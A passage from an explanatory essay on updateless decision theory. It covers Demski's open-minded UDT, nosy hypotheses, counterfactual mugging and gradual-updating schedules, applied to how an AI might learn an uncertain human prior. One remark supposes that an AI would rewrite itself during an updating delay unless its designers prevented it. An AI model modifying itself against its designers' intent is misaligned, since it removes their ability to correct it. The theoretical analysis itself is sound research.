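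He thinks the problem extends to agents that are already updateless. Such an agent's decision tomorrow may be correlated with facts that its decision today is not correlated with, and the agent today would not want its later self to act on those correlations. He asks whether a person's decision about how to program an AI has the same correlations as a decision the resulting superintelligence makes a thousand years later. He expects the person's choice to be correlated mostly with the choices of other humans and evolved species, and the superintelligence's choice mostly with those of other superintelligences. If he is right, people who fix an AI's prior today might not like how the AI later uses it.

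Demski replied that such theorems always depend on assumptions, and that a counterexample helps show which ones they need. Here the assumption would be that taking an action later has the same correlations as binding oneself to it earlier. Finnveden agreed that this assumption would probably rule out his example, but he considered it a big one and wouldn't want to rely on it in practice. Demski sees such theorems as sanity checks, which show that a decision theory behaves reasonably in the easier cases.

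The simplest of the theorems that Demski and colleagues published in March 2025 is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that the agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behavior. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behavior and no self-modification. In a fair world the two are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent. Finnveden's example breaks the fairness assumption, because Alice assigns different expected values to deploying the bot and to having her updateless successor refuse to pay, even though her side keeps its dollar either way.

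The three researchers were not satisfied with this result, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never really has to trust its later self. A realistic agent can't know its answers in advance and has to work out what to do as situations arise. The researchers also proved a theorem for UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, but the proof needs five assumptions. One limits each self-modification to changing a single response. Another requires the agent to know how good its best choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

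These theorems partly support fixing the estimate. A fixed mixture is a single set of probabilities, so in a fair world an AI that uses it to choose a whole policy would have no reason to make itself start updating. But the same is true of any other set of probabilities, including one that gives half its weight to Lizard World, so an AI can have no reason to start updating even if its designers would regret the prior they gave it.

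### No better standard than one's own prior

The imagined critic in Demski's 2024 dialogue thinks an agent must trust its own prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give. An updateless agent makes a sacrifice in one branch only when its prior gives it a good reason, such as a larger gain in another branch. The critic objects that a design that eventually updates would make the agent ignore that reason. Demski replies that such a reason is good only if the prior is good.

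The critic then appeals to *proper scoring rules*, which are ways of grading probabilities so that people always expect the best grade from stating the probability they actually hold. For example, a rule could penalise a stated probability q by (1 − q)² if the event happens and by q² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

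which is lowest when q equals p. The critic cites Ben Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* for the claim that agents who rate beliefs by their usefulness in later decisions tend to end up with a rule of this kind. An agent will therefore calculate that its own beliefs are the most valuable ones it could have.

Suppose the AI weighs P1 and P2 equally. The risky plan's chance of failure is 1 percent under P1 and 30 percent under P2, so it is 15.5 percent under the mixture. Under the mixture, switching to either candidate's figure would add 0.145², or about 0.021, to the expected penalty. But the same calculation under P1 or P2 would favor keeping that prior instead. The argument therefore gives an AI a reason to keep whatever prior it has, but doesn't help designers choose one. One commenter also questioned the premise that priors are subjective, and thought that working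 out what they should be was partly a job for philosophy.

Demski's main reply is that the calculation works only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can believe that Bob's probabilities are more accurate than hers, perhaps because he has more information, without knowing what they are. The *reflection principle* expresses this kind of trust:

$$P_A(X \mid P_B(X) = y) = y$$

If Alice learns that Bob gives X a probability of y, she will give it the same probability. She can trust her own future beliefs in this way too.

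An AI that uses a mixture can have the same trust in whichever candidate turns out to be right. Suppose P1's figure is accurate in branches where people hold P1, and P2's is accurate in branches where they hold P2. If the AI uses the right candidate's figure in each branch, its expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.110. If it uses the mixture's 15.5 percent, the expected penalty is 0.155 × 0.845, or about 0.131. By its own calculation, the AI would do worse if it switched to either candidate now, but better if it could find out which was right and use that one.

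The critic grants this but denies that it requires changing the prior. If Alice's prior already includes her trust in Bob, she will use his beliefs as soon as she learns them. Similarly, an AI with a fixed mixture can treat the discovery that P2 is right as another observation for its policy to respond to. The critic seems to be right about the logic.

Demski's remaining objection is that Bob's beliefs may be too large for Alice's prior to cover every way they might turn out. His beliefs would have to fit inside hers, which may be impossible if they are just as large. Assigning probabilities to every combination of answers to just ten yes-or-no questions takes 1,023 numbers, and Alice would need a probability for every set of values those numbers might take. The critic suggests that an agent with limited computing power might then use updating as a substitute that takes less computation.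 Demski allows that this is one way to see it, but he worries that it still treats the updateless agent as the perfect ideal.

Demski and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they try to extend updateless decision theory to agents that are still working out the consequences of what they know. At any time, such an agent has probabilities for only finitely many statements. A statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any statement the agent has a probability for, so the agent has no probability for it. They describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat that extends the agent's beliefs to these longer statements and, they say, solves the size problem, though several others remain. The designers choosing only between P1 and P2 don't face the size problem, because they have already written both candidates down.

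## The case for updating on which prior is the human one

Demski's main argument for updating is about designers who have written down both candidate priors and still can't tell which is the human one. It comes near the end of the dialogue in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, and the critic who has been defending fixed priors supplies most of the steps.

Demski asks the critic to suppose that people have found the correct human utility function and can build a working updateless AI, so that only the prior is left to choose. The critic recommends using exactly the human prior. Demski points out that nobody knows it perfectly, and the critic replies that the AI should study people, estimate their prior and use that estimate to make decisions. Demski then asks whether the AI should also be updateless about what the human prior is, which would mean keeping whatever guess its designers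 gave it.

The critic thinks the AI should update on which candidate is the human prior. Suppose the candidates are P1 and P2, and the AI will be able to find out which is right. People in fact hold P1, and P2 is so bad that an AI giving the two equal weight would cause a catastrophe by P1's standards. Demski agrees that the AI should update, and adds that people are in the same position as this AI because they are still working out which prior to use.

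This is a narrow conclusion, because the AI would stay updateless about everything else, including Omega's coin.

The argument also assumes that the catastrophe would happen. In the previous section, an AI with a fixed mixture learned whether people valued puppies or rainbows and acted accordingly, so it isn't obvious why the AI here would fail to act on P1. The commenter who brought up the two envelopes called this the post's central argument and couldn't see how it worked. Demski replied that an AI with a fixed mixture can know which candidate is right and still act on the other candidate.

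### When a fixed mixture ignores the answer

An invented example, not Demski's, shows when this happens. An AI can take action A or action B. A is worth 0 under both candidate priors, while B is worth −100 under P1 and +300 under P2. Each candidate has a weight of one half, and the AI will learn which is the human prior before it acts.

The best policy depends on which branches we evaluate with each candidate prior. Suppose first that we use P1 to evaluate only what the AI does in the branch where people hold P1, and P2 only for the branch where they hold P2. Doing A in the P1 branch and B in the P2 branch is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 300 = 150. Now suppose that we use each prior to evaluate both branches, counting each branch at full value. Doing B in both is then worth −200 under P1 and 600 under P2, which averages to 200.

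| Policy | Each candidate counts only its own branch | Each candidate counts both branches |
|---|---|---|
| Always do A | 0 | 0 |
| Always do B | 100 | 200 |
| Follow the finding: A if people hold P1, B if they hold P2 | 150 | 100 |
| Do the reverse: B if people hold P1, A if they hold P2 | −50 | 100 |

If each candidate prior is used to value actions only in the branch where people hold it, the AI follows the finding. If each is used in both branches, the AI does B even after finding that people hold P1, under which B loses 100. It does so despite reading the evidence correctly, because P2 keeps half the weight after the finding and B is worth 300 under P2 in either branch. An AI that updated on the finding would move all the weight to P1 and do A.

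This can happen even if the candidates don't give both branches equal weight. Suppose each candidate gives the other's branch a fraction k of full weight. In the branch where people hold P1, doing B then loses 100 under P1 and gains 300 × k under P2, so the AI does B if k is above 1/3. If B were worth 10,000 under P2, any k above 1 percent would be enough. A candidate with extreme stakes can therefore determine what the AI does in a branch to which it gives little weight.

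Better initial weights help, but they may not be enough to change what the AI does. If both candidates count both branches fully and P1 has a weight of w, the AI does B whenever 300(1 − w) is more than 100w, or w is below 0.75. If its designers were 70 percent sure that people held P1, the AI would still do B even after confirming that they did.

Counting both branches is the natural reading for many beliefs about ordinary facts, though it may sound odd. Suppose B is filling a reservoir, and P2 gives B a high value because the dam is very likely to hold under P2. Whether the dam holds doesn't depend on what people think of it, so filling the reservoir is a good idea according to P2 even in the branch where people hold P1 and expect the dam to burst.

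A single probability distribution can't give each of two branches full weight, because its probabilities must add up to one. If each candidate gives the two findings equal probability, all the scores in the right-hand column halve, but the AI still always does B. In this kind of mixture, as in the first section, a discovery about people is no evidence about the coin.

The envelope example is different because the AI's prior ties the $100 to the result of the computation. It would be a contradiction for the left envelope to hold the money in a world where the right one does, but a dam can hold in a world where people expect it to burst.

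It may seem strange that using free information could make the score worse. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under broad conditions, free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) discusses this theorem and proves a related result for agents who are unsure of their own values. Under quite general conditions, pausing to reflect has positive expected utility if the agent's present valuation of an act equals the valuation it expects to have after reflection, and if it thinks reflection might reveal differences it hasn't noticed.

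The example fits this pattern when each candidate counts only its own branch. B is now worth 100, the average of −100 and 300, and finding out before choosing raises the expected value to 150. But in this calculation, the AI picks its best action separately for each possible finding. When the candidates count both branches, what the AI does after one finding also affects the value it expects from the other branch. Finding out does no harm, because the AI can ignore the answer, but an AI built to follow the answer would score 100 instead of 200.

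As in the previous section, updating does not increase expected utility calculated under the mixture, so a defender of updating has to explain why people should care about something else.

### Nosy hypotheses

Demski calls a hypothesis *nosy* if it also counts what happens in branches where another hypothesis is right. He credits the discovery, and the name "nosy neighbors", to Diffractor, who told him about it privately. *Geometric UDT* explains why the usual mathematics allows such hypotheses, even though it seems to rule them out.

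A complete description of a world makes every proposition true or false, so a utility function could count the locations where "there is a puppy here" is true. If the AI is unsure whether people value puppies or rainbows, its utility function first checks which they value in a given world and then counts those. It counts puppies only in worlds where people value puppies, so it seems that nothing in a world where people value rainbows could affect the puppy count.

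However, one world can contain facts about another. Somebody in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of what the AI would have done if people had valued rainbows. The number of puppies in that simulation is a fact about puppy-world, and a utility function can include it in the score. Demski calls such facts "windows to other worlds". A good enough model of another world can provide one, even if that world isn't real.

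Preventing simulations wouldn't remove all the windows between the two worlds. If mathematical statements are true or false, mathematics contains a specification of both worlds, or at least a close approximation. Demski's example of nosy values is caring about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules. Someone who cares what happens in it in the abstract, and not only on the screens in front of them, has values that reach beyond their own world. Most such mathematical facts don't affect the AI's choice, because it can't control them. The exceptions are those that closely model what the AI does in another branch.

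Beliefs can have the same effect even if people value nothing outside their own world. Suppose that in puppy-world, Omega simulates what happens in rainbow-world and creates or destroys real puppies based on the result. Then even someone who cares only about the puppies around them has a reason to care what the AI does in rainbow-world. Lizard World is another example, because the lizards base their rewards on how an agent behaves elsewhere.

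This route matters most for the human prior. In Demski's dialogue, people already know the utility function, so the candidate priors differ only in their probabilities. One could be nosy simply because it assigns a high probability to an Omega who watches other branches.

Demski explained to a commenter that his examples about values also apply to priors, because we can treat the correct values as a fact about the world. Being unsure of the values then means being unsure which prior is correct.

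### Puppies and rainbows again

The second version of Demski's example keeps the even odds and the values of 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies, but under each hypothesis, the preferred good now counts at full value in both worlds.

| Policy | Value if people value puppies | Value if people value rainbows | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
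| Make whichever people don't value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make whichever people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

The AI always makes rainbows because they are slightly easier to make. If people value puppies, it will know this almost at once and still fill the universe with rainbows. Demski concludes that the simple worry about updateless agents, that they have trouble learning what people value, can be correct after all.

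This result needs very nosy hypotheses, because the stakes are nearly equal. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis counts other worlds at a fraction k. In puppy-world, making puppies is worth 90 by the puppy hypothesis, and making rainbows is worth 100 × k by the rainbow hypothesis. The AI therefore makes whatever people value unless k is above 0.9. In the example with actions A and B, a fraction of 1/3 was enough.

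### Is always making rainbows a mistake?

A commenter under *Geometric UDT* thought that, on Demski's assumptions, the AI should always make rainbows. If neither hypothesis depends on which universe is real, the AI has no reason to find out and should make whatever takes fewer resources.

Demski replied that the even odds could mean two things. If they are the best description of people's preferences, then people have a mixed preference, and he agrees that the AI should make rainbows. But the odds could instead express uncertainty about people's true values, just as a doctor who gives even odds to two diagnoses is unsure which disease the patient has. If the odds express uncertainty, Demski thinks the AI would serve people best by maximising whichever values are really theirs.

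The commenter asked whether this would lead back to rainbows if the odds express uncertainty and people are also sure that their true values, whichever they are, are nosy. While working through his reply, Demski came to see the point and accepted that the usual argument for having an AI learn people's values, that learning raises expected utility, depends on the hypotheses not being nosy.

He still rejected the conclusion. If people value puppies, always making rainbows is a catastrophe that the AI could have avoided. Demski would accept lower expected utility, by people's current estimates, for an action that they know is better by their true values, even though they don't know what those values are. He compares this to the kind of statistics that assumes a population has a true frequency and looks for methods with guarantees about it.

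Demski may not be able to get the guarantee he wants. Suppose one AI makes whatever people value and another always makes rainbows. If people care only about the real world, the first AI is never worse for them. People who value puppies get 90 from the first and nothing from the second, and people who value rainbows get 100 from either. But people with nosy values also care about what happens in the other possible world. If they value rainbows, they also count rainbows made in the world where people value puppies, so they get 200 from the second AI and only 100 from the first.

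Following the evidence is therefore sure to be at least as good only if people care just about their own world, and the example assumes they don't. Demski was defending his own proposal, in which the hypotheses bargain with each other. This guarantees each hypothesis at least the expected utility it would get from an updating AI, which is a different comparison.

The last two rows of the table are also awkward for Demski's view. If people value puppies and are completely nosy, they get 90 from an AI that makes whatever they don't value, the same as from one that makes what they do. The first AI would make puppies only in a world that isn't real, but these people would value that just as much. Demski wonders whether *Knightian* uncertainty, where nobody can put definite probabilities on the hypotheses, could justify his view. An agent that planned for the worst case would reject always making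 rainbows, which might be worth nothing. But it would be indifferent between the last two rows, because both guarantee 90.

If that indifference seems absurd, it's probably because people aren't completely nosy. They may care about other worlds but care more about their own. This weakens the commenter's argument, but it doesn't always make a fixed mixture safe. When k is one half, always doing B is worth 150 under the mixture and following the finding is worth 125, so the AI does B. If people hold P1, they lose 100 in their own world.

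If they hold P2, they do better with the fixed mixture by their own prior, because always doing B is worth 450 to them and following the finding is worth 300. But the extra 150 comes entirely from a branch that didn't happen. Someone who accepts updateless reasoning can reply that Omega's reward also comes from a branch that didn't happen, and that they would still pay after tails. Demski recognises this reply and says that anyone who thought nosy hypotheses always made sense might see these cases as ordinary counterfactual muggings and be content with a fixed prior.

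The two cases differ in who would have agreed to the bargain. Before the toss, people gave even odds to heads and tails, and at those odds they would have wanted to pay. But perhaps nobody ever held the equal mixture of P1 and P2 as a view about B. The mixture may reflect only the designers' ignorance of what people believe, and people who hold P1 would have turned B down at any time. If the mixture is instead the designers' considered view and people share it, then it is the human prior, and the AI has nothing left to find out about which prior is the human one.

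This is a good reason to treat ignorance about the human prior differently from ignorance about a coin, at least for designers who accept the case for using human beliefs. It rests on the claim that people didn't want the AI to maximise expected utility under the mixture, and it doesn't show that updating would score higher on that measure.

### Following a process instead of an average

According to another comment in the same discussion, the problem comes from describing people as if they simply assigned even odds to two candidates for some ideal right answer. People also want the AI to follow a good process, one that they believe will settle whether they value puppies or rainbows. A correctly built AI would follow that process instead of maximising an average. On this view, updateless reasoning seems fine for people who had no such wish.

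For the human prior, the process could be the AI's study of what people believe. The designers would then tell the AI to judge its actions in each branch by the prior the study identifies there. In the example with A and B, this means using the scores in which each candidate counts only its own branch, and under those scores the best policy is to follow the study's finding.

The process view recommends the same behavior as Demski does in that example, but for a different reason. Demski thinks the AI should revise the distribution it uses to score policies. On the process view, the designers wrote the wrong distribution, and a better one would not need revising. This view is attractive because it keeps the ordinary updateless rule, but it requires designers to say what counts as carrying out the process well. An AI that stopped its study too early could also identify the wrong prior and treat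 the matter as settled.

### Removing nosy hypotheses

Designers could also try to keep nosy hypotheses from having any influence. With luck, the hypotheses could cancel out without any intervention. A commenter argued that Lizard World affects an updateless agent only if worlds that reward a behavior outweigh worlds that punish it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem, but still doubted that everything would cancel. He expected that an AI with a broad prior would often be influenced more by other possibilities than by what it knew about its own branch.

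Suppose we add a third candidate, P3, to the example with A and B. P3 values B at −300, and all three candidates have equal weight. If each counts every branch fully, P3's −300 cancels P2's 300, and the values of B add up to −100 in every branch. The AI now does A whatever it finds out about which prior people hold, even if it finds that they hold P2.

Cancelling is more useful when the candidates are only partly nosy. If each counts the other branches at a fraction k, the total for B in the branch where people hold P2 is 300 − 400k, which is positive when k is below 3/4. The total is negative in the other two branches. The AI therefore follows the finding below that threshold, whereas with two candidates it did so only below 1/3. But designers can't count on their remaining candidates being this well balanced.

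A more direct solution is to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero. Demski objects that human values may well be nosy. For example, many people who think slavery is wrong think it would be wrong even in a society where everyone approved of it. Demski suggests calling hypotheses that aren't nosy "nice neighbors", but one commenter complained that such neighbors don't care if everyone around them is being tortured.

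If the true values are nosy and the AI gives them zero probability, no evidence will lead it to them. An AI that updates doesn't need to exclude nosy values, because it can drop them if people turn out not to hold them and act on them if they do.

It can also be hard to know which hypotheses to exclude. The commenter with the envelopes couldn't make sense of an AI that values paperclips even in the world where it values staples. Demski replied that his position doesn't depend on nosy hypotheses making sense. A broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which he thinks is hard to remove without learning. This argument is stronger against a fixed mixture of thousands of machine-generated priors than against a mixture of two that the designers chose and can examine, though they may miss some windows in those two as well.

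### Keeping each candidate to its own branch

Designers could instead keep the nosy candidates but limit where they apply. One commenter called this a "cheap fix". The designers' mistake, on this view, was to tell the AI to maximise human values globally, when they should have told it to act on the values it observes locally. For candidate priors, a simple version of this is the rule

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} w_i \, E_{P_i}[U \mid \pi, \text{people hold } P_i]$$

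It differs from the fixed mixture in the previous section only in the added condition. The P2 term in the sum now scores the AI's policy on the assumption that people hold P2, so the high probability P2 gives to the dam holding no longer supports filling the reservoir in the branch where people hold P1. The AI's action in that branch affects only the P1 term, so the weights don't affect the choice, and the AI acts exactly as if it had updated on which prior people hold. It can still pay Omega after tails if that prior makes the bet worthwhile.

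This works when a candidate is nosy in the way the dam example is, but not when the nosiness comes from a belief about Omega. Suppose that, according to P2, if people hold P2, Omega will check what the AI would have done if they had held P1, and will reward them if it would have done B. The reward arrives in P2's own branch, so the added condition leaves it in the sum. If the reward is large enough, the AI will do B when people hold P1. Demski makes the general point in the comments on his 2024 post. Formally, a hypothesis scores only the worlds where it holds, but it can still depend on what happens in other worlds because the worlds where it holds contain facts about the others.

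To close this gap, the designers could tell the AI to ignore how its action in one branch affects the value of the others. The AI would then choose what to do in the P1 branch by P1 alone, and what to do in the P2 branch by P2 alone. That is the same as updating on which prior is the human one. The AI would also give up trades between the branches, including ones worthwhile by both P1 and P2.

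## Rules for updating gradually

An agent could stay updateless about recent facts and update on them once they are old. It would then pay Omega over a coin tossed this morning but not over one tossed ten years ago. Such an agent would still gain from bargains between branches, but branches that didn't happen wouldn't affect its choices forever.

### Old coins and imaginary lizards

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* opens with a counterfactual mugging that never stops. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100 every week because of that one toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which it predicted the agent would have paid after tails. Demski assumes the agent can afford this, values every dollar equally, and gives less weight to later weeks so that the totals stay finite.

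Under the prior, paying is still worth $4,950 in the hundredth week, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay at first would feel foolish by then, having given up $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed. For anyone who wouldn't feel foolish, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi.

Several commenters found the example unconvincing. One thought the case was much like Omega visiting once and asking for a recurring payment, and it is hard to see why paying in instalments would make a good bargain bad. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already agree with him, and now prefers to argue from Lizard World.

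Suppose that the inhabitants of Lizard World, who reward updateful behavior elsewhere, pay R dollars for each counterfactual mugging the agent would refuse on Earth, and that the prior again gives the two worlds equal probability. Paying Omega is then worth half of $4,950 per mugging, and refusing is worth half of R. The agent therefore refuses whenever R is above $4,950, however long it has lived on Earth. If Lizard World had a probability of one in a million, an updateless agent would still refuse, but only if the lizards offered more than about $4.95 billion per mugging.

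The example challenges an assumption behind the usual claim that updateless agents pay Omega, namely that the agent is created in front of Omega with the right probabilities already in place. A realistic agent needs a broad prior so that it can learn how the world works and gather evidence that Omega is honest. The claim then holds only if nothing else in that prior affects the decision, which Demski finds implausible.

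### Two conditions on learning

Demski states two conditions that an agent might meet to learn. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₙ be that prior updated on the agent's first n observations.

*Eventual Learning* requires the agent at time t to choose as an updateless agent would if its prior were P_f(t):

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi} E_{P_{f(t)}}[U \mid \pi]$$

Here f(t) is the number of observations included in the scoring distribution. It never decreases, and it grows without bound, so every observation is eventually included. The agent can still respond to observations not yet included.

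*Learning-UDT* requires that for every n there is a time tₙ after which all of the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. The agent must therefore eventually agree with each of P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, and keep agreeing with it.

Because P₀ is on that list, an agent that meets Learning-UDT behaves like an ordinary updateless agent in the long run. A commenter didn't see why the agent wouldn't just move from P₀ to another prior. Demski replied that P₀ has to support every decision after t₀, so agreeing with each version once isn't enough.

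An AI with a fixed mixture can meet this condition. In the puppy and rainbow example, the original mixture and the updated one agreed when each hypothesis counted only its own world. With nosy hypotheses, the two mixtures disagreed if people valued puppies, so no AI could have agreed with both.

The condition also can't be met in the weekly mugging, because P₀ favors paying forever while the version updated on tails favors refusing forever. Learning-UDT therefore mainly restricts the prior, which must not contain endless bargains between branches. The critic in Demski's dialogue objects that such a prior would be delusional unless reality also limits these bargains. Demski concedes for the moment that reality doesn't limit them.

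He gives two reasons why the limit might still be worth studying. First, theories of learning often assume that an environment contains no traps (mistakes an agent can't recover from), even though real environments do. Assuming that branches affect each other only to a limited extent could serve the same purpose. Second, an agent with finite computing power can believe in only finitely many connections between branches at a time, so a realistic version of the theory might include a limit automatically. It is an open question whether a prior can be broad enough to learn about problems like Omega's and still satisfy Learning-UDT.

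Eventual Learning instead changes the decision rule, so it works with any prior. Demski doesn't firmly endorse it as a requirement of rationality, and he uses it mainly to show how badly an ordinary updateless agent can fail to learn.

### Nine weeks of paying

Demski doesn't specify f, so this example uses an invented schedule. Let f(t) be t/10 rounded down, where t is in weeks. There is one observation a week, and the first is the coin in the weekly mugging.

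In weeks 1 to 9, f(t) is 0. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, but it still scores policies by the original even odds, so it pays each week. In week 10, f(t) becomes 1, the scoring distribution takes the tails result into account, and the agent permanently stops paying. By then it has lost $900. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have predicted the same nine payments and given the agent $90,000.

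If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the same agent never stops paying. In week 30 its scoring distribution includes only the first three tosses, so the thirtieth is still an even bet. Demski wants this result, and it depends on f growing slowly. An agent with f(t) = t also satisfies Eventual Learning, but it is fully updateful and refuses from the start. (In a footnote, Demski says that a fully updateful agent would count as meeting Learning-UDT. That can't be right for the weekly mugging, where such an agent never agrees with P₀.)

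The schedule can also make an agent start paying. Suppose its first observation is that it lives on Earth, Omega tosses a new coin each week, and the lizards offer $6,000 for each refusal. The agent refuses for nine weeks because of the lizards' offer. In week 10 the scoring distribution rules out Lizard World, and the agent pays from then on.

Eventual Learning doesn't specify how long the delay should be. With f(t) = t/1000 rounded down, the agent would pay 999 times, losing $99,900 after tails and gaining $9.99 million after heads. Under the original prior, each extra week of paying adds $4,950 in expected value, so the best delay is endless, but once the agent accepts that the coin landed tails, the best delay is zero. Choosing between these answers requires a criterion other than expected utility, and Demski suggests a bargain between the branches over how often to pay.

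A delay also leaves the agent with a reason to bind itself. If each week counts for 1 percent less than the one before, paying forever is worth $495,000 by the original prior, and stopping after nine weeks is worth about $42,800. In week 1 the agent would give up as much as $452,000 to stop itself from ever updating on the result of the toss. Gradual updating is therefore dynamically inconsistent, like immediate updating, and designers who chose it would have to keep the AI from rewriting itself during the delay.

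### The same delay for the human prior

Suppose that every week the AI has to choose between actions A and B from the previous section. A is worth nothing, and B is worth −100 under P1 and 300 under P2. The candidates have equal weight, and each counts both branches in full. The AI's first observation establishes that people hold P1.

With the schedule above, the AI knows this from week 1 but keeps doing B until week 10. The table compares the three designs over a year.

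| Scoring distribution | Weekly mugging: lost after tails | Weekly mugging: gained after heads | Choice of A or B: lost by P1, which people hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | $5,200 | $520,000 | 5,200 |
| Updated with the delay | $900 | $90,000 | 900 |
| Updated immediately | $0 | $0 | 0 |

The delay makes no difference if the candidates count only their own branches, because the AI then follows the finding even with a fixed mixture. It matters only when an AI with a fixed mixture would ignore the finding.

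When it does matter, it is harder to justify than the delay in the mugging. People who thought the coin was fair would have wanted the AI to risk $900 for an even chance of $90,000, but people who hold P1 would never have agreed to lose 900 on B.

The AI loses more if it makes the discovery later. Under this schedule, its twentieth observation doesn't enter the scoring distribution until week 200. If the AI needs 20 weeks of study to find out that people hold P1, it will keep doing B for another 180 weeks even though it knows better, losing 18,000. A guarantee that it will learn eventually also helps little if one wrong action can cause a catastrophe, which is the danger in Demski's own argument for updating on the human prior.

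Waiting doesn't reliably protect the AI from acting on a mistaken finding under this schedule. Suppose the first week's evidence wrongly raises the weight of P1 to 90 percent, and in week 8 the AI discovers that people really hold P2. The scoring distribution includes the mistake from week 10 but doesn't include the correction until week 80. In between, B scores −90 + 30 = −60, so the AI does A for 70 weeks even though it knows that the people it serves would value B at 300.

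The obvious response is to update at different speeds on different facts. An AI could accept what it learns about the human prior immediately and what it learns about coins slowly or never. Its designers would then need a way to tell which facts belong in which group.

### What gradual updating does about strange hypotheses

Ordinary Bayesian agents can also act on strange hypotheses, such as the god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Gradual updating doesn't help with this hypothesis, because a god who never intervenes in this life leaves no evidence, and so no schedule for accepting evidence will make it less likely. Gradual updating does help against the lizards, because life on Earth is evidence against being in Lizard World, and they lose their influence once the scoring distribution includes that evidence.

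Another earlier objection was that lizards with opposite incentives might cancel out. Suppose Lizard World has a probability of 1 percent and its inhabitants pay the agent $1 million for each refusal. Refusing Omega is then worth $10,000 and paying is worth about $4,900, so the agent refuses. If there is also an Anti-Lizard World, with a probability of 0.9 percent, that fines the agent $1 million for each refusal, refusing is worth only $1,000 and the agent pays. But if the reward and the fine are both $10 million, refusing is worth $10,000 again, so the agent refuses. The larger the stakes, the more exactly the two worlds have to balance. An agent that eventually accepts that it is on Earth doesn't need them to balance, although they can still influence it until then.

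### Safe and harmful updates

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on these questions, doubts that any general rule can separate the facts an agent should accept from those it shouldn't. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) describes a trade-off between the benefits of learning and of acting consistently across branches. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. Learning this could help with tasks it can't yet foresee. But if Omega makes an offer that depends on the digit, an agent that lets its knowledge affect its answer will lose the bargain.

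If the agent knew what was coming, it could have both benefits. In Soto's example, the digit will be useful only if a quiz show host asks about it, so the agent could plan to compute it for the host and ignore it everywhere else. The trade-off arises because agents usually don't know which situations they will face or which facts will help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, since it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the hard part is deciding whether a later action should depend on a fact. An updateless agent can decide in advance to behave updatefully, but it has to use its prior to make that decision, and it can't later change its mind about which updateful strategy is best. Learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use doesn't help either. If the choice depends on what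 the agent has learned, the agent has already updated. Otherwise, it might as well have chosen at the start.

This also applies to the schedule f. Somebody has to choose it before knowing which facts will be dangerous to accept, and people with different priors will choose differently.

The proposal to update only on the human prior faces the same difficulty. A commenter under Demski's post asked why we should expect nobody to punish an AI for updating on "our own beliefs", which are just one more part of reality. Omega punished such updating in an earlier example, where being ready to update cost the AI about $1,225 in expectation. Demski replied that he was comfortable assuming there would be no such punishment to prove clean results, as long as the theory also behaved fairly sensibly when the assumption failed.

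He also thought an agent could get some of both benefits by accepting Omega's offer a limited number of times. The commenter answered that this only divides up the decisions, and that in each one the agent still has to choose between updating and not updating. Demski saw no conflict between the two claims. Both are true in the nine-week example, since the agent gets $90,000 after heads and limits its loss after tails to $900, but each week it either pays or refuses.

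Soto argues convincingly against a rule meant to work for every possible prior. Designers don't need a rule that general, and Soto allows that the problem may be solvable in particular cases, including for our own prior. An Omega who punishes an AI for learning about people may be so unlikely, by human beliefs, that it is safe in practice for the AI to update its estimate of the human prior. The designers don't know exactly what those beliefs are, but they can check whether such an Omega is unlikely under both P1 and P2. If it is, they don't have to choose between the two first.

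### Updateless about physics, updateful about logic

An agent could also sort facts by kind instead of age. A commenter under Demski's post agreed that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, and proposed an agent that is updateless about physics but learns about logic. The commenter's formal version requires the agent to have "no regret", which roughly means that in the long run it does about as well as the best available policy would have done. The commenter believes this implies something like Eventual Learning but has not proved it.

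A reader of Soto's post suggested a similar division, in which an agent updates on the results of its own computations but not on its observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it could still cooperate in the situations that seem likely in practice. It would do badly if Omega often made offers that depended on digits of pi, but the reader saw no reason to expect many such offers.

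In the weekly mugging, such an agent would keep paying forever if the bet was on a coin flip, but if it was on a digit of pi, the agent would stop once it had worked out the digit. At least one commenter on Demski's post had a similar intuition, and would pay for single coin flips but leaned towards never paying for digits of pi. They reasoned that the coin could have landed heads without contradiction, whereas a different digit of pi would contradict other things we know.

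Soto had two doubts about the division. Philosophers since W. V. Quine have questioned whether a sharp line separates truths of logic from truths about the world, though Soto was willing to assume that advanced AIs would all draw it in the same place. Soto worried more that other agents might not follow the rule and might gain an advantage over those that did. Another commenter defended the line, arguing that an agent with unlimited computing power could work out every digit of pi but would still have to look at the coin to learn how it landed.

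Even a perfectly sharp line would not solve the problem of the lizards. The agent knows by observation that it lives on Earth, so if it is updateless about all its observations, it will still weigh the lizards' offers by their prior probability.

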